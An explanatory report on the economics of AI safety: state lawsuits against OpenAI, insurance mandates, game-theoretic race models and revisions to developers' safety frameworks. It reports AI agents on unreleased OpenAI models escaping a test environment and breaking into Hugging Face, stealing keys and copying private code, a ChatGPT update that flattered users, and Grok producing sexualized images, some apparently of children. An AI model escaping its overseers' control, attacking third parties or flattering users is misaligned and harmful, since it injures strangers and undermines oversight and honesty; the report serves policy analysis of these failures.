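Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state wants damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 for each violation, so a million violations could cost OpenAI $10 billion. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes the product liability claims as the most important. If a court agrees that ChatGPT is a product, like a car or a drug, OpenAI could face many more claims. Under strict product liability, a victim has to show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless.

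Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. They allege that ChatGPT encourages suicide and violence and gives dangerous medical advice. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar suit that Texas filed later that month.

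Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds. Such a claim gives a company an incentive either to make its products safer or to promise less, and only the first helps teenage users.

California's case is closer to the $200 billion example, because the victims were strangers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Attorney General argues that the public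 shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from such experiments.

Pressure from customers could hardly have prevented this, because OpenAI wasn't selling the models yet. According to the complaint, OpenAI had also left out or removed safeguards that it puts in its public models. California blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but it still has to prove this. In Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), OpenAI says it is reviewing other cases of misbehaving models and has found nothing close to the July attack.

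Tracing the harm is already difficult. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The victim in this case noticed the attack and could name the attacker, but a smaller organization might not have been able to do either.

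Even a successful suit takes years. Florida asked for a temporary injunction in late September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the case as undecided. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that the two sides have argued over whether a state jury should hear the case. Meanwhile, OpenAI has changed the product. Fortune notes that everything in the eight states' suits may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the states doubt that this version is much safer.

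The precedent for the eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI is the case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children, and it agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) points out that Meta's new safety measures did not bind its rivals. OpenAI now says it wants rules that apply to every AI company.

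An $18 billion settlement is large enough to change a company's behavior when the harm is common. If $50 million of work on child safety cut the chance of that settlement by one percentage point, the work would be worth $180 million to the company. If the same money cut the chance of an equally expensive but rare accident by only 0.1 point, it would be worth $18 million, and the company would not spend it. Lawsuits are therefore better at preventing harms that occur thousands of times and are recorded in chat logs than at preventing a disaster that has never happened.

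Some companies act before they lose a case. Kentucky sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies had already changed their policies and practices to prepare for investigations. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers may be another example, though it is hard to know how much lawsuits influenced it.

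### Requiring insurance

Insurance could make a company pay for a risk before the accident instead of years later. Suppose a law made the developer in the example carry $100 billion of cover, and the test cut the annual chance of the accident from 1% to 0.9%. A premium that just covered the expected payout would fall from $1 billion a year to $900 million. The company would save $100 million by spending $50 million, so it would run the test, as it would with any required cover above $50 billion.

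Insurance can also increase harm, because a company has less reason to avoid losses that its insurer will cover. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making the company pay part of each loss, inspecting its work, charging more for risky behavior and refusing to insure companies that ignore safety rules. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

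Trout thinks insurers could make frontier AI safer, but only under a carefully designed law. Covering everyday mistakes would add little, because customers and courts already punish those. Trout would require cover for catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude, and would encourage the main developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly. The law would forbid developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, since they would then only be promising to pay themselves. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to watch the others, because all of them would pay for one company's accident.

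Trout works for a company that insures AI and would benefit if more developers had to buy cover, though the paper states that the company did not fund the research. The paper also includes critics' evidence that insurers in other industries have underpriced policies to win customers, rewarded companies for superficial compliance, and even encouraged them to hide information that could be used in court.

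Pricing the insurance is the harder problem. The example works only because the insurer knows that the test cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9%. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate such numbers, and an insurer that charged the same premium either way would give the developer no reason to run the test. Insurers can also pay only so much. A $200 billion loss is more than insurers worldwide usually pay for a year of natural disasters, and an insurer owned by a handful of AI companies might fail along with them. A payout would be meaningless if the accident killed a large part of humanity.

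A narrow insurance mandate still looks worth trying for accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars, which are too big for some developers to pay for but small enough for a pool to cover. Its main benefit may be the inspections. An insurer with $100 billion at stake would want to examine a test environment before agents escaped from it, whereas California began asking questions after they had escaped. But this depends on liability law. A policy pays only what the developer owes, so the insurer has little reason to inspect if victims can't prove their case.

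### Which safety the market rewards

| Harm | Who suffers | What it costs the developer | Reward for preventing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI invents a tax rule | A paying business and its client | Lost sales and lower fees, within months | Strong |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions | A user and their family | Bad publicity, then perhaps a settlement years later | Moderate and late |
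| A criminal uses the model for scams | Strangers | Little, and the criminal may be a paying customer | Weak |
| Agents escape during testing | Strangers | Fines and lost trust, if someone traces the attack | Weak until it happens |
| A catastrophe | Potentially everyone | At most, everything the company has | Far smaller than the harm |

The market rewards safety most when the person at risk is also the buyer and can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Buyers often can't tell the difference. An accounting firm can check a tax return but not whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so a developer can win the firm's business with a convincing statement about safety instead of an expensive test.

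Some safety work protects both customers and strangers. A model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to the accounting firm and probably also less likely to break out of a test environment. Developers will pay for that work because it helps them sell the model. They have much less commercial reason to pay for secure test environments or for people to watch agents that no customer has used. CyberScoop reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

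## How competition changes the choice between speed and safety

A developer loses more by delaying a release when it has a rival. Suppose two companies are working on the same product, and each must either wait for more safety tests or rush. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a company that rushes while its rival waits wins 80% of the time. If there is a disaster, each company would lose 200, whoever caused it. The chance of a disaster is 1% if both wait, 4.5% if one rushes and 8% if both rush.

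| | Winner takes all | Winner gets 60, loser gets 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 48 each | 48 each |
| Rush while the rival waits | 71 | 47 |
| Wait while the rival rushes | 11 | 35 |
| Both rush | 34 each | 34 each |

A company that rushes alone, for example, expects to win 80 and lose 9 to disasters (4.5% of 200), which leaves 71. When the winner takes all, rushing pays 23 more than waiting, whatever the rival does. So both rush, and each gets 34 instead of the 48 it would have had if both had waited. They could promise each other to wait, but either would gain by breaking the promise.

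If the winner instead gets 60 and the loser 40, rushing still adds 30 percentage points to a company's chance of winning, but winning is worth only 20 more than losing. The company therefore gains 6 by rushing and loses 7 from the added danger. Waiting is now best whatever the rival does, although the total prize is still 100 and neither company cares more about the public than before. The same is true whenever the winner's share is below about 62. How companies share the gains from AI can therefore affect how safely they develop it.

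Even when both companies wait, they may take more risk than the public would want, because the 200 doesn't include harm to anyone else. Researchers have built more complex versions of this game, called race models, and they disagree about whether more rivals, more information or a worse disaster makes a race more dangerous.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it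 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here. A team that knows nobody's capability has a one-in-five chance of winning against four rivals, so it probably won't suffer from its own lack of care, while cutting safety still improves its odds of winning. Knowing capabilities also increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has little other hope of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When all teams know every team's capability, a leader ahead by 0.1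 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Adding teams can also reduce the danger. When the maximum capability is 10, skill matters far more than cutting corners. If each team also knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Less enmity always helps. Halving it lowers the figure for five fully informed teams from 67% to 45%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to profit sharing. A loser who collects part of the winner's profit has less reason to fear losing, which is the reasoning behind the 60–40 split.

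These percentages are high partly because, in this model, a team with no safety precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Teams also can't buy more safety with more money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, more goes to speed, and the AI is more dangerous when it arrives.

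They also find that above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. With fewer companies, each expects to benefit from building AGI, even allowing for the danger. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same happens in the two-company game if each company loses 700 in a disaster. When both rush, each expects to lose 6, but a company that waited while the other rushed would expect to lose 11.5.

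The critical size also determines whether more money makes AI safer. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also lowers the risk, because companies spend enough of the extra money on safety, but in a market above that size it raises the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a large market but increase it in a small one. A government can't tell from the model alone whether today's handful of frontier developers is above or below the critical size.

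### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

In the two-company game, the companies slow down once a disaster would cost each of them more than about 857. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reaches a similar result for countries racing to build AGI. According to Tan's summary, restraint becomes stable when the expected loss from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

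Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this breaks down once a race is under way. In this model, a disaster is equally likely whichever side deploys first, and it hurts both sides equally. A player choosing between leading and following therefore faces the same expected loss either way, and the loss drops out of the comparison. Deploying first beats following once the value of the AI exceeds

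I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

but it is worth the risk only if the value exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ ((1 − S) × π)

where I is the cost of the investment, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each player and S the follower's share of the prize. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

| Investment of 10, 90% chance that the AI is safe | Deploying first beats following above | Deploying is worth the risk above |
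| --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster costs 200, follower gets nothing | 11 | 33 |
| Disaster costs 2,000, follower gets nothing | 11 | 233 |
| Disaster costs 200, follower gets 40% | 56 | 56 |

Even if the disaster were ten times worse, no one would wait, and the range in which they deploy at an expected loss would be wider. In this example, giving the follower 40% of the prize eliminates that range, but with the worse disaster the prize would have to be split almost equally.

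The two models differ on whether one company's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In the two-company game, a company that waits lowers the risk by 3.5 percentage points. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't lower the risk because the rival deploys anyway. Tan's assumption may fit the last weeks of a race, when both sides have a finished system, but it is less convincing for the years before, when slowing down can still give safety researchers time.

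Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. A separate RAND report treats this as an open question, since rivals may invest and imitate until they catch up, or AGI may make an early lead permanent. So far rivals have caught up within months, so today's prize looks more like one that several companies share. But companies may race for the prize they expect later, and some expect a lasting lead.

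Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that either view can hold, depending on the level of danger. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and the danger grows as the more advanced company gets further ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, always racing at full speed is no longer stable, and two equally advanced companies can keep to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

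In one worked example, two equally advanced companies would each earn 16% more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. In the equations, the range of conditions where companies gain by slowing down together but lose by slowing down alone gets wider the more one company's progress hurts the other's profit.

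### When competition makes companies wait

Competition can also delay a product's release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that can each release a product now or test it privately first.

In a simple example, two companies each have a product with a 20% chance of being unsafe. If a product is safe, the whole market is worth 1 in each of two periods, and if it is unsafe, the seller loses 5. A company that releases immediately and has the market to itself expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. Suppose private testing catches every fault. If the companies cared only about their combined profit, both would test first. Each could then expect to make 0.4 if the two products have the same faults.

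But suppose a company that releases first later keeps 80% of the market instead of half. The extra 30% of the market has value only if both products turn out to be safe. If the products have identical faults, both are safe 80% of the time, so the extra share is worth 0.24 on average, more than the 0.2 lost by releasing early. Both companies therefore release immediately, and each makes 0.3.

If the faults are unrelated, both products are safe only 64% of the time and the extra share is worth 0.19. A company then releases early only if it expects its rival to do the same, and otherwise waits. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". Racing is therefore more likely when products share the same weaknesses, and the researchers point out that most AI developers build on similar methods.

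When private testing is poor and the products have the same faults, each company may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what happens to its customers. As a result, fewer products come out early than would maximize the companies' combined profit. Choi and colleagues count this as a distortion too, though the delay may benefit people whom an unsafe product would have harmed.

The model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent any further harm. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not an AI model that anyone can download or one that has escaped its developer's control.

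### How much of the danger comes from the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. Three developers start with AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, they use half of their computing power to make models more capable, reach the goal in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses them to illustrate the model, not as estimates.

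| | Computing spent on capability | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule maximizes their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Developers in this model balance the value of arriving earlier against the danger they add. Waiting lets safety knowledge build up, which reduces the danger. A racing developer accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

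N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is how much a month's delay reduces the value of future income, κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. (Total hazard is the monthly risk added up over the whole period.) With Gan's numbers, this comes to 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25%.

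Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of this gap. The other 0.5 points come from an externality. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two developers bear the rest.

The contest looks less dominant when measured by its effect on the chance of catastrophe. Removing it first lowers that chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if each developer first had to count all the danger its own research adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterward would supply only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%. If the race starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe, that average drops to 44%, so the externality becomes slightly more important than the contest.

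These shares depend heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds, so Gan chose the value that makes racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability. The calculation therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed the other forces don't explain. The model also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race and fixes the share of computing that goes to safety. If developers learned nothing from safety research over time, even the common rule wouldn't slow them down.

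Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more developers mean more danger. Two developers would face a 53% chance of catastrophe and four would face 81%. These figures assume that adding developers doesn't change the total danger unless it changes the pace at which they work. If each new developer instead brings its own danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

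Publishing every finding immediately would also slow the race in this model, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, foreign rivals would read the findings too, and developers would probably keep some research private.

### What people do in a race, and what nobody has measured

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

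Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The difference in maximum risk had no significant effect, and neither did people's general attitude to risk. In comparisons they had not planned, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Because these comparisons were unplanned, somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

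The result fits Armstrong and colleagues' idea that a close rival makes a team less careful. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas in the race models a disaster harms everyone. How people play for small payments is also weak evidence of how a board of directors would act.

None of the race models measures how likely a disaster is, how much safety a month of testing buys or how much being first is worth, and their results can change completely with those numbers. Sharing the prize works only if companies take the danger seriously. If the companies in the two-company game believed the chances of disaster were a tenth as high, the added danger from rushing would lower their expected payoff by only 0.7, and even a 52–48 split wouldn't stop them from rushing.

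Most of the models also assume that more safety means less speed, so they apply better to tests and delays that customers don't pay for than to safety work that helps sell the product.

### Whether a careful leader can slow the others

Some people at AI companies argue that a careful developer should stay at the front so it can push its rivals to be safer. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". If one leading company adopts a safeguard and still does well, customers, employees and governments will ask why the others haven't.

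In the two-company game, setting an example by waiting fails, because the company that waits gets 11 while its rival rushes and gets 71. An example works only if it reduces what the rival gains by rushing. Suppose customers who have seen a well-tested product become wary of untested ones, so that rushing alone wins only 55% of the time. A company that rushes then gains 5 but loses 7, so both companies wait. This works only for dangers that customers can check for themselves.

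A leading developer might also commit to going slowly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the commitment is believable, which can leave every company better off. The effect is modest in Gan's model. When one of three developers cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a shared rule would achieve. The rivals slow down partly because the prize is large compared with everything else they could lose. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one developer would make the others speed up.

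In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader can do better by slowing down and letting its rival catch up, after which both keep to the pace of safety research. This works only if the danger is high enough that the rival would also prefer to stop racing, and the leader expects it to do so. Safety research also can't be too far behind, or the leader would have to wait so long that it would prefer to keep racing, even at the risk of disaster.

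Rivals also need to see whether the others are keeping a promise to go slowly. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so one that breaks its promise can build a lead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could help rivals notice sooner. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but the teams choose a safety level once and can't react to each other. Companies that can react can use the same information to check whether a rival has slowed down.

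Better information about a rival can still make a race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can never restart once they stop, each unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make things worse, because each company loses less by continuing until it sees the other stop. Cooperation returns only when detection is fast enough.

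A careful leader may also want to warn others when it discovers a dangerous ability, but the warning can reveal how far its research has come. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), a rival sometimes responds by speeding up its own research, so the most advanced laboratories hold back their warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but also makes each one more likely to prompt a rival to speed up. A confidential channel to the people who need to prepare defenses can reduce this problem.

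The leader also has to stay ahead, which adds a strong competitor to the race. Tan points out that a company has another reason to hurry if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it would lose 200 in a disaster, and it thinks its own AI has a 95% chance of being safe but its rival's only 90%. Deploying first is then worth an extra 10 to it. The rival may believe the reverse, and then both have more reason to rush, though at least one of them is wrong.

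If one company really is safer than its rivals, the world may be better off if it wins, and its lead may give it time for tests that a company in a close race would skip. The case for a safer company staying ahead is strongest for safeguards that are cheap, visible and useful to customers, because rivals lose little by copying them. It is much weaker for a six-month delay, which a rival can use to catch up.

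## What companies did when safety and revenue conflicted

OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly promised to put safety ahead of speed in certain circumstances. They rewrote or dropped some of these promises when keeping them became expensive. Both companies have also held back models they could have sold.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

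The wording made this less generous than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its supply every year. If the team got 20 units a year, its share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. Even so, 20 units was a lot to give up when ChatGPT, then less than a year old, needed the same chips.

In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the researchers across its other teams, and Altman agreed that the company had "a lot more to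 do".

Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, and Fortune's sources were anonymous. But their accounts agree with his, and OpenAI didn't respond with figures showing what the team had received.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to add stricter safeguards before going further if, for example, a model became able to help people make biological weapons. In an early version quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety measures.

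The promise had an exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, explain that the exception at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

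The policy did change what Anthropic built while the required safeguards were affordable. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched the filters on in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The policy's later levels would have been much harder to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the strictest security standard, meant to stop the world's best government hackers, as "currently not possible".

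On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

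Anthropic also found that its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial took so long that better models were available before it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results made it hard to persuade them. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive safeguards or a pause.

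The new promises to delay apply only to models that could replace or greatly speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
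| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close rival presses on with weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most because it describes the situation in which a company loses the most by pausing. In the two-company game, a company does worst when it waits while its rival rushes, and Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that situation.

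Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe may be right, but that depends on how other companies respond. In Gan's model, the others slow down a little too, and the risk falls. Anthropic also had an obvious financial interest in reaching the conclusion it did.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't have to meet. It kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that was better than its own and that it could copy at similar cost.

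Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework", since the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now disregard all AI companies' safety promises.

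The footnote means that Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But many people believed it had and gave it credit for that promise, and as Williams and Freund point out, the company did little to correct them.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, tightening some parts and loosening others. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where it hasn't promised to. Anthropic has also given the trust that oversees it the power to request outside reviews. But it no longer has to show the full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. It says some of the information has become too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company.

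### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI published its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Since an April 2025 revision, it has sorted dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes to severe harm, and must have safeguards during development too.

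In the same revision, OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, as did OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

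These conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could cut its own rate to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, and it could argue that the cut adds little risk because criminals can already use the rival's model. If every developer had such a clause, the others could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. The most useful condition is the duty to announce any change, because it would at least give outsiders a chance to object.

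In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's change of corporate structure, calls the new document "watered-down". For example, the older framework commits OpenAI to having outsiders test its models, but in the new one OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly covers models it releases.

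OpenAI's more expensive promises remain voluntary, because it risks penalties under California law only if it breaks the newer framework. That framework was written for legal compliance, and such documents naturally promise less than voluntary ones.

Other developers have also rewritten their rules, and not only to loosen them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in more detail how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it added a new set of capability levels to track.

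### A flattering chatbot and an undressing tool

Consumer products create a different pressure because a feature can be both popular and harmful. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had done the safety and behavior checks it had promised before each launch. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers had raised concerns.

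OpenAI released the update anyway, because users in a trial had liked it, and began withdrawing it three days later. In a fairly candid account, the company admitted that it was wrong to trust the trial over the testers. User approval is a poor test of safety because people tend to like being told that they are right.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was slower to act. Its rules for users banned pornographic images of real people and any sexualization of children, but it also advertised a "spicy" mode for its Grok models. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, some 23,000 of them apparently of children.

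Musk first said that users who made illegal images would face the consequences. X then limited the image tool to paying subscribers. The British government said this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. X said it would stop the tool from putting real people in revealing clothing only after governments threatened action and some blocked Grok. Most of the victims weren't customers, so X and xAI lost little revenue by ignoring them.

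### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, roughly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's unreleased models took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, they took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal passwords and keys, and copied several private collections of code.

OpenAI had publicly stressed that developers should monitor the AI systems they use internally. It also had several chances to stop the tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May, a team at the company saw models reaching the open internet. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI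 repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. A week later, Altman was in Washington to argue for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). In late August, OpenAI published a technical report that included the warnings it had missed.

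*Not For Private Gain* argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and doubts that the company was considering only its mission in making these decisions. OpenAI replies that it focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and that the safeguards in its public products would probably have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had better safeguards but wasn't using them on models that had no customers.

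OpenAI has a partial defense. Testers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do at its worst, and the warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did to staff handling one alert among many. But these points explain the decisions in May and June better than the decision to restart the tests on July 7. Either carelessness or haste would explain the restart, and no public document shows that anyone weighed the risk against revenue. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems, though the campaigners consider OpenAI's case the most serious.

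### When companies held back

In 2019, before it had any products, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting the history of that decision. By 2026, delaying a model meant giving up a lot of revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic both still delayed models.

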